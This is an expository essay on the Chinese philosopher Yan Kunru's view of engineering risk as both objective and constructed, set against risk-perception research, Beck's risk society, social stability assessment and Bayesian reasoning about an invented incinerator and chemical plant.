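# Yan Kunru's philosophy of technological risk: perception, uncertainty and assessment

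## Who Yan Kunru is, and the debate about risk that Yan entered

Yan Kunru (闫坤如, born 1977) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes on the risks of engineering projects and, since 2018, on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Yan (2016) argued in *Perception of Engineering Risk and Its Implications to Ethics* that engineering risk, the possible harm from a construction or industrial project, is both objectively real and subjectively constructed, and her work on risk rests on this thesis. A badly sited chemical plant can poison its neighbours whether or not anybody worries about it, but how great a risk people see in it depends on what they know, their attitudes and how they think.

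The thesis affects who may judge a technology. Yan does not want the people best equipped to measure risk to have the last word, as they would if risk were only a quantity in the world. Residents who opposed a plant that engineers had found safe would then simply be mistaken. She also rejects the opposite result, in which risk is only a construction, the engineers' figures are one opinion among several, and nobody can tell a well-founded fear from a rumour. She puts duties on engineers, but also asks for communication between the parties to a project and for an ethics of decision in "social stability assessment", the Chinese practice of judging, before a project is approved, whether it may cause public conflict.

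Her training helps explain the mixture. According to South China University of Technology's *Yan Kunru* (2016), a staff profile, she studied philosophy at Hebei University, then logic at Wuhan University, and from 2003 to 2006 philosophy of science and technology at Sun Yat-sen University. She taught logic, analytical philosophy and "dialectics of nature", the Marxist study of nature and science from which the Chinese philosophy of technology grew. She held a chair at South China University of Technology when the paper on engineering risk appeared, and was still there when she turned to AI in Yan and Ma's *Ethical Problem of Artificial Intelligence and Its Protocol Path* (2018) and Yan's *Robot Ethics* (2019). By the time of Yan's *Reflection on Education of Science & Technology Ethics* (2024), she had moved to South China Normal University. This account of her views rests on the abstracts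 of these four papers, which give her conclusions but only outline her reasoning.

### What "risk" means

Some of the disagreement about technological risk is about what the word "risk" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* lists five common technical senses. The word can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Decision theorists also call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known.

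All of these rest on an everyday sense of "risk", which Olsen Friis, Pedersen and Hendricks (2009) include in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*. In this sense, a risk is something unwelcome that may happen, but we do not know whether it will. The term "technological risk" is used in this broad sense, to mean possible harm from making or using a technology. Yan seems to use it this way too, since she lists unpredictability among the objective features of a risk, which would fit poorly with a definition that required known probabilities.

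Professional risk analysts usually mean the product, which goes by the name of expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power, brought this usage into risk analysis, and some analysts now accept no other. It is attractive because it puts very different dangers on one scale, so that a government can compare nuclear power with coal. But it also gives equal scores to risks that few people would regard as equal. Suppose one project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person. The first gives 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 expected deaths, and the second gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

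The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases in which departing from the arithmetic looks reasonable rather than like a mistake in multiplication. A cautious person might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. A rule that minimises expected deaths forbids this choice, because it has twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005). The same rule requires us to expose one person to a 90% chance of death if the alternative is to expose a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. Many would call that unfair to the one person.

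The product also leaves out whether people chose the danger or had it imposed on them. A defender can reply that "size of the harm" may include unfairness, dread or lack of consent. This saves the formula, but whoever fills in the number is then making moral judgements, and skill in measuring pipes and pressures gives them no special authority over those. Other philosophers want to replace the probability instead. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* examines two proposed replacements, how easily the harm could have come about and how abnormal it would be, and rejects both as guides to decision.

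All this assumes that somebody knows the probability. The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty on this point in 1921, as The Actuary Magazine's *Beyond Risk Management* (2026) recounts. In Knight's sense, a risk is random but measurable. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are missing or only partly known, as when a forecaster can say only that the chance of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.4. In the worst case, people do not even know which outcomes are possible.

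The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. Only dice, coins and other textbook devices have probabilities that anyone knows for certain, so almost every real decision is to some degree a decision under uncertainty. An engineer with decades of failure records for a valve can reasonably treat its failure rate as known. For a new type of valve, there are only experts' estimates, which need constant revision. An engineer who puts a single figure for the new valve in a safety report is choosing to simplify, and readers cannot tell from the figure how much of it is based on records and how much on judgement.

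### Real or constructed

Realists about risk hold that risk is a measurable property of the world that exists before anyone judges it. Ordinary usage partly supports this view. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. In the risk sciences, "objective risk" normally means the frequency of a given kind of harm. Realism also comes with a view about method. *The Differentiation and Integration of The Two Schools in Risk Analysis*, a paper from the School of Philosophy at Renmin University of China, traces the split to the 1970s and describes the objectivist school as relying on numbers and expert knowledge. The constructivist school criticises the numbers and wants more qualitative methods and a role for the public.

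Constructivists hold that culture and institutions shape what counts as a risk. Guo Hongshui (2013), in *当代风险的科学建构* ("The scientific construction of contemporary risk"), applies this argument to science itself. Guo holds that modern science has produced many risks by making some of them legitimate and leaving others unresolved, and that expert-led assessment can add higher-order risks. An official limit on "acceptable" exposure illustrates the point. Exposure below the limit may still cause harm, but no one has to deal with it. Guo would keep the experts but have government supervise them and the public take part.

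Pang and Shao (2026), in *Social Construction Mechanism and Governance Path of Emerging Technology Risk*, divide the social construction of risk into three stages. A risk arises within a social system, groups then describe and interpret it as they compete over who gets to define it, and individuals form their perceptions from the information that reaches them.

Much of this is plausible as an account of how people come to *believe* in a risk, but it does not show that the risk exists only in the belief. Even the complaint about official limits makes sense only if there is an objective risk, since otherwise there would be no harm below the limit to overlook. Realists also face a problem when they measure risk by frequency. This works well for valves and car crashes, but a first-of-its-kind plant has no record of accidents, so its "measured" risk includes a good deal of expert opinion.

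Others had tried to combine the two views before Yan did. Among the definitions that Guo collects, the philosopher Li Bocong's is close to the realist view. It defines risk as an indeterminacy that may bring harmful consequences for individuals, groups or society. Yang Xuedong's definition combines the possibility of future harm with people's judgement and understanding of that possibility. This is very close to Yan's thesis and older than her paper, so the combination alone is not her contribution. Her narrower and more useful contribution is to ask why the parties to an engineering project see the same risk differently, and to draw ethical duties from the answer.

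The labels "realist" and "constructivist" are not clear-cut, and quantifying risk does not make someone a realist. Xu, Qiao and Chen (2025), in *Research on the paradigm and value of Mega-risk in science and technology*, count the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff among the constructivists, although they credit this group with an early attempt to quantify risk through probability theory.

### Beck's "risk society" in China

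Risk became a major subject for Chinese philosophers because of a theory from sociology. Ulrich Beck published *Risikogesellschaft* ("Risk Society") in Germany in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He argued that industrial societies had fought mainly over the distribution of wealth, and that the advanced ones were now also fighting over the distribution of the dangers that come with producing it.

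Zhang Qingxiong (2021), in *反思现代风险社会中的危与机* ("Reflections on crisis and opportunity in the modern risk society"), explains that Beck thought modern risks differ from old ones in being systemic, uncertain and global. The uncertainty concerns the kind of harm as well as its probability. Farmers always knew that drought might come, and insurers later learned to calculate the odds. But nobody had thought of mad cow disease, so nobody had estimated its probability. British farmers added animal protein to cattle feed because it raised milk yields, and the trials at the time showed no problem. The disease takes about five years to appear in cattle.

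Beck claimed that wealth collects at the top of society and risk at the bottom. Poor people live beside refineries, and dangerous industries move to poor countries. But money protects the rich only temporarily, because fallout and a damaged climate eventually reach the people who profited. Beck called this the boomerang effect.

Beck partly agrees with both camps. He thinks the hazards are real and can harm people who have never heard of them. But he also sees a struggle over what the public will recognise as a hazard. On Zhang's reading, businesses hire experts in this struggle to call the dangers unproven. More knowledge is only part of the remedy, because science leads to new unknowns as it resolves old ones. Beck wanted institutions to take precautions against harms they cannot yet identify.

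A Chinese translation of the book came out in 2004. Xu, Hu and Miyoshi (2022), in *Transformation and Future Prospects of Research on Socio-culturally Constructed Risk in China*, report that Chinese scholars had worked on definitions of risk since the 1980s but began to engage seriously with risk-society theory only in this century, especially after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Philosophers soon developed their own versions. Zhang Chenggang (2007), in *A Reflection on the Paradox of Technological Risk*, argued that technical systems are so complex and tightly coupled that risk is bound to arise, and that relying on more technology to solve the problems technology causes is circular. Ouyang Guangming and Song Fengtian (2010), in *现代性“技术批判”理论分析及其风险社会理论的转向* ("The critique of technology in modernity and its turn to risk-society theory"), saw the theory's benefit as political because it brought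 the choice of technologies into public debate.

How well the theory fits China is open to dispute. Xu and colleagues point out that Beck based it on Western modernisation, whereas China modernised so fast that pre-industrial, industrial and post-industrial conditions exist side by side. They add that the government leads risk management in China and society has a weak role, so officials and experts keep much of their authority to decide what counts as a risk. If they are right, applying a theory that gives the public's judgement independent weight would require more change in China than in Beck's Germany.

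### Why engineering is a separate subject

Yan wrote in 2016 about *engineering* risk, and in Chinese philosophy that word names a distinct field. English speakers often think of engineering as applied science. Li Bocong, who has worked on the philosophy of engineering since the 1980s, rejects this and treats science, technology and engineering as three connected activities, none of which reduces to another. On this view, scientists discover what already exists, technologists invent, and engineers create something that was not there before. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chinese Context and Future Directions in Philosophy of Engineering*, note that the Chinese language helps support this distinction. The Chinese word *gongcheng* (工程) is close to "project" or "construction" and suggests many people working together, while the English word hints at individual ingenuity.

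Li also argues that engineering cannot have begun as applied science, because people were making things long before there was any science. He sees compromise as central to engineering, which must balance conflicting demands such as cost, strength and safety, whereas a scientist may not compromise over the truth. He counts political, economic, ethical and environmental considerations as part of engineering work itself, and he follows a project from planning and design through construction and operation to how people use the result.

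His book *Introduction to the Philosophy of Engineering: I Create, Therefore I Am* appeared in 2002. A research centre followed in 2003 and a journal in 2004. The Chinese Academy of Engineering has supported joint work between philosophers and engineers since 2004. The field was therefore already established in China when Yan wrote about engineering risk.

This setting affects what a theory of risk has to explain. A project stands in a particular place and puts particular people at risk, whereas a scientific hypothesis can be wrong without hurting anybody and an invention may never be used. Li calls the engineers, managers and workers who carry out a project the "activity community". Yan's "engineering subjects" are the parties who perceive and bear the project's risks, and they see the same dam or chemical plant differently.

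## The 2016 account: why people see the same engineering risk differently

In her paper on engineering risk, Yan starts from the thesis that such risk is both real and constructed. She observes that the parties to a project perceive the same risk differently, and that each party's perception can change. She lists five objective causes: the nature of the risk, its familiarity, potential for disaster, unpredictability and uncontrollability. The three subjective causes are people's knowledge of the risk, their attitude to it, and their "cognitive strategies", or ways of reaching a judgement. Yan proposes three remedies to "eliminate or reduce" the differences, so that people can assess a risk reasonably and control it effectively.

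An invented case shows how these causes might work. A city plans to build a waste incinerator 600 metres from a housing estate. The engineer designing it and a resident of the estate both ask how dangerous it will be.

| Yan's cause | The engineer | The resident |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the risk | Thinks of a fault that raises emissions for a few hours | Thinks of a child who falls ill in twenty years |
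| Familiarity | Has worked on a dozen such plants | Has never been inside one |
| Potential for disaster | Pictures one furnace out of action | Pictures a whole estate poisoned |
| Unpredictability | Has failure records for most of the parts | Cannot tell what the chimney is releasing today |
| Uncontrollability | Can order a shutdown | Can only move away |
| Knowledge | Knows the filters | Knows that families grow vegetables downwind |
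| Attitude | Accepts small risks as the price of getting rid of waste | Accepts no added risk to a child |
| Cognitive strategy | Multiplies probabilities by harms | Remembers a fire at another plant |

The resident is not simply less informed than the engineer. If the engineer's calculation leaves out the vegetables, it misses one way poison could reach people. Both may also change their minds. News of another fire might frighten the resident even though nothing about the planned incinerator has changed, and the engineer might worry more after learning that the operator neglected the filters at its last plant.

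Yan's argument has a gap here. The disaster potential of an incinerator can explain why people fear it more than a car park, but it cannot by itself explain why the engineer and the resident disagree about the incinerator, because it is the same for both of them. To explain their disagreement, Yan needs something that differs between them.

### What psychologists have measured

Yan's objective causes look much like the qualities of risk that the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic began to measure in the 1970s. In their approach, the "psychometric paradigm", researchers ask people to put numbers on their impressions of many hazards and look for patterns in the answers. Xie Xiaofei and Xu Liancang (1995), two psychologists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, introduced it to Chinese readers two decades before Yan's paper. They defined risk perception as a person's feeling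 for and understanding of objective risks in the outside world, a definition that already joins a real risk to a subjective response.

The classic study is *How safe is safe enough?* by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978). Its 76 participants, from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, considered 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some participants scored the risk of death from each, giving the least risky item 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others scored benefits in the same way. Everyone then said how much safer or riskier each item could acceptably be, and rated it on nine seven-point scales. The scales included whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, whether skill or care can avert the harm, and whether it kills people singly or in large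 numbers.

The nine scales overlapped so much that two factors accounted for most of the variation. Later researchers called these factors "dread risk", which is high for harms that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and "unknown risk", which is high for harms that seem new, delayed and poorly understood.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. The order of the risks had changed little. The rank correlation with the 1978 results was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two similar factors appeared and accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

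One comparison from the replication fits Yan's account well. Participants gave "large construction", the item nearest to her engineering projects, an average risk score of 38 and nuclear power 64. They also rated nuclear power as newer, harder to control (2.19 against 4.15 for construction, where 7 means controllable) and more catastrophic (5.97 against 4.06, on a scale from single deaths to mass deaths).

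Other results fit Yan's account less well. Smoking scored 56 for risk, although participants rated it as old, fairly controllable and likely to kill people one at a time. Presumably they also considered how many people smoking kills. And when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, more controllable risks scored *higher*, by about 15 points for each step on the scale. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 items, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one quality, so I would not treat this as a refutation of Yan on control. But it is a reason not to assume that her five objective causes act separately and all in the same direction.

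The evidence is also mostly about averages, whereas Yan asks why individuals and groups differ. In the replication, agreement between participants about the riskiness of the 30 items was only 0.37 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), down from 0.50 in 1978, when the participants came from a more uniform group. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007), a study in Santiago, Chile, found that the psychometric qualities explain differences between people less well than differences between hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), however, reports that two factors, catastrophic potential and "social and personal exposure", can be informative about individual participants.

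Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, including some linked to newer worries such as global warming and fake news. Dread and unknown risk appeared in the averages but had only modest support in individual answers. Individual answers did show a very strong link between benefit and risk, with people seeing less risk in an activity the more benefit they saw in it. The averages in the two earlier studies had shown no such link. Yan's list doesn't include benefit, unless it comes under attitude. Benefit could matter a good deal in the incinerator case, because the city gets rid of its waste and the engineer earns a fee, while the resident has to live with the lorries.

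### Whether familiarity is objective

Familiarity does not fit well among Yan's objective factors. The age of a technology is objective, since anyone can look up when the first incinerator opened, but it is the same for the engineer and the resident, so it cannot explain why they disagree. The engineer's experience with a dozen plants could explain it, but that experience is a fact about the engineer, and it affects the engineer's view of the risk largely through knowledge, which Yan counts as subjective.

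The psychometric studies do not support the objective reading, because their measure of "newness" is participants' own ratings. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, pointed out that the early research seemed to assume that such qualities belong to the risk itself. If they did, people should agree about them fairly well. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, agreement was 0.26 on newness and 0.24 on control, the lowest of the nine scales, compared with 0.76 on how well science understands each risk. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, since the task took about 90 minutes, but carelessness would not obviously affect ratings of newness more than ratings of scientific knowledge.

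Control differs from familiarity, despite the low agreement. The engineer can shut down the furnace and the resident cannot, whatever either of them believes, so control is an objective fact about each person's position. Yan could therefore count both the features of the hazard and people's positions in relation to it as objective, and keep "subjective" for what goes on in their minds. Control, exposure and a share in the benefits would then be objective causes that differ from one party to another, as her explanation requires. Familiarity would be subjective, like knowledge. The change also matters in practice, because a lecture about filters will not remove the cause of the resident's fear if that cause is her lack of control over the plant.

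### Three remedies

Yan's first remedy is the responsibility of engineers. According to *Ethics risk communication and the culture of engineering*, this might involve informing the public about technology and its consequences, and learning how non-experts see risk instead of dismissing their views. The engineer in the example would have to explain the filters and also ask about the vegetables.

Engineers may not have the power to do what their duty requires. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Engineering Management Ethics in the Context of Engineering Practice in China*, argue that an ethics built around engineers does not fully fit Chinese practice because managers are so important in it. They want managers to bear the main ethical responsibility. An engineer can recommend a better filter, but a manager may control the budget and decide whether to publish the emissions data. Yan could easily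 accept this amendment, since her "engineering subjects" include more than engineers.

Communication, her second remedy, acts most directly on knowledge. It can correct a false belief about dioxins or a false assumption about what people eat. Its limits are clearer in a case from Japan. *リスクとそのコミュニケーションについて* ("On risk and its communication") discusses people who lived outside the evacuation zones but moved to western Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Natural radiation is generally higher there, so they might have received a lower dose by staying in the Tokyo region. Some did not change their minds even after this information spread widely.

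The article suggests that the people who moved may have given more weight to radiation for which somebody was to blame than to radiation from rocks and soil. This can make sense to someone who thinks that wrongdoing matters in itself, though not to a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. Distrust of experts and a preference for the natural over the artificial are other possible explanations. The article also notes that experts can justify overriding people's judgement for their own good only under certain conditions, one of which is that those people lack information or the capacity to judge. That condition is not met if the people who moved understood the doses and weighed them differently.

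The third remedy is an ethics of decision for social stability assessment. Assessors look for possible sources of conflict and grade the risk, and *Research on the Problem of Social Stability Risk Assessment for Major Projects* (2019) describes this assessment as an important basis for approving a major project. The methods can be quantitative. For example, *Social Stability Risk Analysis of Large-scale Engineering Construction Projects Based on SEM* uses a questionnaire and a statistical model to estimate how much different factors contribute to the risk of conflict over a large airport.

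Researchers disagree about what to look for when people oppose a project. *A Study on Social Risk Assessment of Major Projects* traces conflict to whether the affected groups expect a project to benefit them, to be safe and to be legitimate. Only the second of these expectations is about physical danger. *The Formation and Prevention to the Social Risk of NIMBY Project*, on facilities that people do not want near their homes, focuses on anxiety and recommends relieving it. The first approach gives officials a reason to ask whether a resident's complaint is fair, while the second could make it easier for them to treat the complaint as a symptom of anxiety.

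The distinction matters because the procedure grades the risk of conflict rather than the risk of poisoning. A dangerous incinerator whose neighbours know nothing about it could therefore receive a better grade than a safe one whose neighbours are frightened. Officials can improve a bad grade by making the plant safer or by getting the neighbours to object less. An ethics of decision would have to rule out the second method.

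Cong, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Research on strategies to deal with and resolve the risk*, describe a more promising use of the procedure. Planners of the Linping water purification plant had difficulties with their first site and had to choose again. The second time, they improved the scheme, took local residents to see similar plants elsewhere in China, drew up a plan for public participation in the environmental assessment, and graded the sources of possible conflict. Because they changed both the project and how they communicated about it, we cannot tell from this case how much the communication achieved.

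### Error or disagreement

Yan's phrase "eliminate or reduce" makes differences in perception sound like defects, and some of them are. Suppose the engineer puts the annual chance of a serious toxic release at 1 in 10,000 and the resident puts it at 1 in 100. They cannot both be right, and failure records from similar plants are relevant evidence. The engineer may be the one who has to revise the estimate, for instance if the records come from better-maintained plants.

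Now suppose the resident and the engineer come to agree on 1 in 10,000. The resident still objects, because the whole city produces the waste but the people on one estate breathe the smoke, and nobody asked them. The engineer thinks the risk is too small for this to matter. More failure records will not settle the argument, because it is now about when some people may impose a risk on others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (1998) lists this among the main ethical questions about risk, along with who should define risk and who should evaluate it. The resident and the engineer need a fair way to decide, and one of them may still disagree with the result.

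Disagreements about facts and values are hard to separate in real disputes. A resident who rejects the operator's figures may be making a reasonable factual judgement about the operator. The figures also depend on values, since somebody has to decide which releases are "serious". Todayama, in *Risk and the central problems of philosophy of science*, questions whether there is a "real risk" that perceived risk merely distorts. He follows the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette in holding that separating the real risk from the public's bias already involves value judgements.

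The Japanese philosopher Iseda Tetsuji had already raised a more general difficulty in *応用科学哲学の問題としてのリスク* ("Risk as a problem for applied philosophy of science", 2005). He argues that two common models of risk analysis, the positivist and the social constructivist, are untenable because they reflect positions that philosophers of science have already refuted. Positivists wanted a science of pure observation, free of values, but scientists need background assumptions to interpret what they observe. Strong constructivists treated scientific findings as products of social agreement, but could not easily explain why experiments so often overturned what everyone had agreed on.

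This is awkward for Yan, whose thesis takes something from each of these untenable positions. If "objective reality" means that engineers can identify a risk without making any value judgements, and "subjective construction" means that society creates the risk, then Yan's thesis has the problems of both positions and also contradicts itself.

Her best reply is that the two halves of the thesis are about different things. Whether the incinerator will poison anyone, and how often such plants fail, does not depend on what people think. But people do construct the *judgement* of risk when they choose which harms to count, how much evidence to require and how to weigh a harm to a few against a benefit to many. Neither claim commits her to positivism or to strong constructivism. To make this reply, however, Yan would have to give up the more striking claim that the risk itself is partly constructed,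 and apply "eliminate" only to differences that rest on factual mistakes.

This reply would also bring her close to the alternatives that Iseda prefers. One is Shrader-Frechette's "scientific proceduralism", in which objectivity comes from open criticism, including criticism from the people who bear the risk. Another is the philosopher Deborah Mayo's proposal to examine how risk assessors use their evidence, so that critics can detect errors even where values have influenced the assessment. Iseda agrees with much of both but finds their treatment of uncertainty too coarse, and refines it with degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in.

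On a proceduralist reading, Yan's second and third remedies are part of what makes an assessment reasonable, not just ways to win acceptance for one experts have already finished. For the incinerator, that would mean letting the resident challenge the engineer's assumptions before the city approves the site, and changing the plan if her objections warrant it. The city might move the plant, share the benefits with the estate, or give residents the power to have the furnace shut down when emissions pass an agreed limit. With that power, the resident would have less reason to fear the plant, even if her values and her estimate of the probability stayed the same.

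## Judging and deciding when the probabilities are not known

People who decide when to shut down a plant usually don't know how likely an accident is. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) traces risk analysis to public worry about new technologies in the late 1960s and describes its aim as knowledge of risks that is as exact as possible. But according to *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty*, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, the probabilities it needs are often unavailable even for technologies in use, and always unavailable for future technologies whose basic structure is new.

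Yan says unpredictability is one reason people perceive risks differently, and she wants people to assess risks reasonably, but her summary of the 2016 argument names no method for doing so. No text in which she develops a method was available for this account, so the one discussed here, Bayesian decision theory, is a general method and not Yan's own. It is relevant to her thesis because it allows for both a fact about the plant and different personal judgements of that fact.

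### Revising a belief

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Bayesian decision theory as built on subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something, and utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. Bayesians add rules for revising the probabilities and for making choices using both.

Suppose a company opens a chemical plant of a new type, whose design may have a hidden defect. An engineer puts the chance of a defect at 1% and a resident puts it at 20%. Accident records cannot settle the matter, because there is no other plant like it. The two do agree that a defective plant would have a 50% chance of a leak in any given year, and a sound one 5%. In the first year there is a leak. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

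P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis that the design is defective and E is the leak. P(H), the prior, is the belief in H before the leak. P(E|H), the likelihood, is the chance of a leak if the design is defective, and P(E) is the chance of a leak whether or not it is defective. For the engineer, P(E) is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0545, so the new belief is 0.005 / 0.0545, or about 9%. For the resident it is 0.1 / 0.14, or about 71%.

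Odds make the arithmetic easier. A leak is ten times as likely at a defective plant as at a sound one, so each leak multiplies the odds of a defect by ten. The engineer's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99 after one leak, 100:99 after two and 1,000:99 after three. This assumes that the leaks are independent for a given design, so a leak in one year doesn't change the probability of a leak in the next.

| Years, each with a leak | Engineer's belief in a defect | Resident's belief in a defect | Gap |
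|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| 1 | 9% | 71% | 62 points |
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 46 points |
| 3 | 91% | 99.6% | 9 points |

Suppose closing the plant means a loss of 10 units and leaving a defect uncorrected means a loss of 50. If *p* is the probability of a defect, staying open has an expected loss of 50*p*, so closing is better once *p* is above 10/50, or 20%. After one leak, the resident should want the plant closed but the engineer should not. A second leak raises the engineer's probability of a defect above 20%, and after the third neither has much doubt.

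### What this offers Yan's thesis

In this example, the state of the design is the real part of the risk, and the starting beliefs are the constructed part. The two people's starting beliefs can differ widely without either person being irrational, and shared evidence then brings both people's beliefs closer to the truth.

Their probabilities do not move steadily closer, however. The first leak more than triples the gap between them, although both have revised their beliefs in the same direction and by the same rule. Someone at a public meeting that week could easily conclude that one side was ignoring the evidence. The resident's odds stay about 25 times the engineer's throughout, but the difference stops mattering once their probabilities reach 99.6% and 91%, because the plant should be closed at either level.

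Each year without a leak is also evidence, and it roughly halves the odds of a defect. Five such years would lower the resident's estimate from 20% to 1%, the engineer's starting estimate.

Yan observes that people's perceptions of a risk change, and Bayes' rule gives a way to tell which changes are reasonable. News of a fire at another plant should raise the resident's fear only if such a fire is more likely when the local plant's design is defective than when it is sound. That would be the case if the two plants shared a design, but if the fire started in a warehouse, the news should make no difference.

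### When disasters are rare

The example is easy because leaks are frequent. Suppose people fear an explosion instead, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 at a defective plant and 1 in 10,000 at a sound one. A defect still makes an explosion ten times more likely, but thirty years without one would lower the resident's belief that the plant is defective only from 20% to 19.6%, and only an explosion would raise it.

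Wang Gang and Li Sheng (2025), in *The Problem of Subjectivity of Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, raise the same difficulty about science in general. They present a proof by the statistician Leonard Savage that, as independent evidence accumulates, the probability that it will favour the true hypothesis over a false rival by any given factor approaches 1. Different priors then "wash out". But the proof concerns the long run, which might be longer than a scientist's life or even human history, and scientists have to work with limited data.

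A Bayesian can reply that we should watch for something more common than the disaster, such as near misses, corroded valves or failed tests of single parts. The proof includes a measure of how much this helps, called the "expected quality of information" of an observation. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, averaged over the possible outcomes, assuming one hypothesis is true. If the plant is defective, a year spent watching for leaks scores about 600 times higher than a year spent watching for explosions. This is a good reply where engineers understand how small failures lead to large ones, but they may not understand this for a new technology.

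Wang Gang and Li also object that nobody can estimate how fast beliefs will converge. That seems too strong for cases like the leaks, where anyone who accepts the likelihoods can work out the speed. The more serious problem is getting people to accept the same likelihoods, and Wang Gang and Li ask why two people who disagree about so much else should agree about those.

If the resident suspects that the operator reports only one leak in ten, a year without a reported leak lowers her belief from 20% to about 19%, rather than to 12% as it would if she trusted the reports. She and the engineer can therefore apply the same rule to the same record and learn different things. Bayesians can treat the operator's honesty as one more hypothesis and look for evidence about it, but installing a monitor that both sides trust may be simpler. Yan's remedy of communication would then have to cover who collects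 the evidence as well as who explains it.

Independence is also a problem. Wang Gang and Li point out that scientists design new experiments based on earlier results and often change the hypothesis as they go. Similarly, if plant operators replace a valve after the first leak, a leak in the second year is evidence about a slightly different plant.

### Defending the starting belief

When evidence is scarce, conclusions depend mostly on the prior, so it matters whether anyone can defend it. On the most permissive Bayesian view, any set of starting beliefs is acceptable as long as it obeys the axioms of probability. Wang Gang and Li illustrate the problem with this view using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if somebody observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it until later and it is blue. Every green emerald seen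 so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Only the prior can make the first hypothesis more probable than the second, and the permissive Bayesian cannot criticise a person whose prior does the reverse.

A more ordinary version of the puzzle arises in engineering. Fourteen years without incident fit "the plant is sound" and "the plant is sound until its seals perish in year fifteen" equally well, so an engineer who dismisses the worry about the seals needs a reason from outside the plant's own record, such as laboratory tests of the material. Dogmatism is another danger, because someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero for a defect will stay at zero however many leaks there are.

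Some Bayesians restrict the choice of priors with the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them. The result depends on how we describe the possibilities. In an example that Wang Gang and Li use, a factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, so the chance that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm seems to be 1/2. The same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, so the chance that the next has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre seems to be 1/8, although this is the same event. For the plant, dividing the possibilities into "sound or defective" gives a 50% chance of a defect, while dividing them into "sound, bad valve or bad vessel" gives 67%.

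The rule for revising beliefs needs a separate defence. Bayesians argue that a person who plans to revise beliefs in any other way will accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Wang Gang and Li answer that holding inconsistent beliefs at one moment is irrational, but that changing one's mind between two moments may lose money without being irrational.

Bayesians defend subjective priors by arguing that a competent scientist's judgement is often the best guide available, and that the method makes this judgement an explicit premise that others can dispute. Some add that it makes sense to speak of scientific objectivity only when people with widely different opinions have come to agree. Wang Gang and Li think each of these replies deals with only part of the problem.

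The engineer and the resident may not need to agree on the correct prior to decide about the plant. After one leak, closing it is the better choice for anyone whose prior was above about 2.4%, so they have to ask whether there is good reason to start below that figure. Records from related designs might provide such a reason. If they don't, the engineer's 1% is a weak basis for keeping the plant open. After two leaks, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

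### What the number leaves out

Even a well-founded probability may not answer people's questions about a risk. Xu, Qiao and Chen criticize two attempts to quantify risk, Fischhoff's in the early 1980s and the philosopher Martin Peterson's use of expected harm in the early 2000s, for focusing on the form of the number and neglecting ethics, including fairness and the weighing of benefits against risks. They believe that some of these values cannot be measured at all.

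Bayesians can again count unfairness or lack of consent as part of the harm, here within the 50 units. This works for one person's choice, but a plant affects many people, and the total doesn't show how the losses are divided among them. Suppose the operator would bear all 10 units of loss from closing but only 8 of the 50 units of damage from a defect, while the neighbours would bear the other 42. The operator would then lose less by staying open, even if it were certain of the defect. The neighbours, who would lose nothing from closure, would want the plant closed if there were any chance of a defect.

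The total is still useful because it shows that the operator's choice is bad for everybody taken together. But someone has to decide, without help from Bayes' rule, whether to add up losses in this way and whether the neighbours' 42 units should count for more because they never agreed to the risk.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle, the main alternative, allows people to act before they have a reliable probability. Wang (2026), in *The Ethical Principle of Risk Governance*, traces it to a German clean-air bill drafted in 1970 and enacted in 1974. Under German policy, the state must prevent actions that cause harm. When actions create a risk, it should analyse the risk and order precautions if they seem appropriate. The Rio Declaration of 1992 spread the principle worldwide and tied it to threats of serious or irreversible harm. San Francisco's version forbids the city from using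 a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

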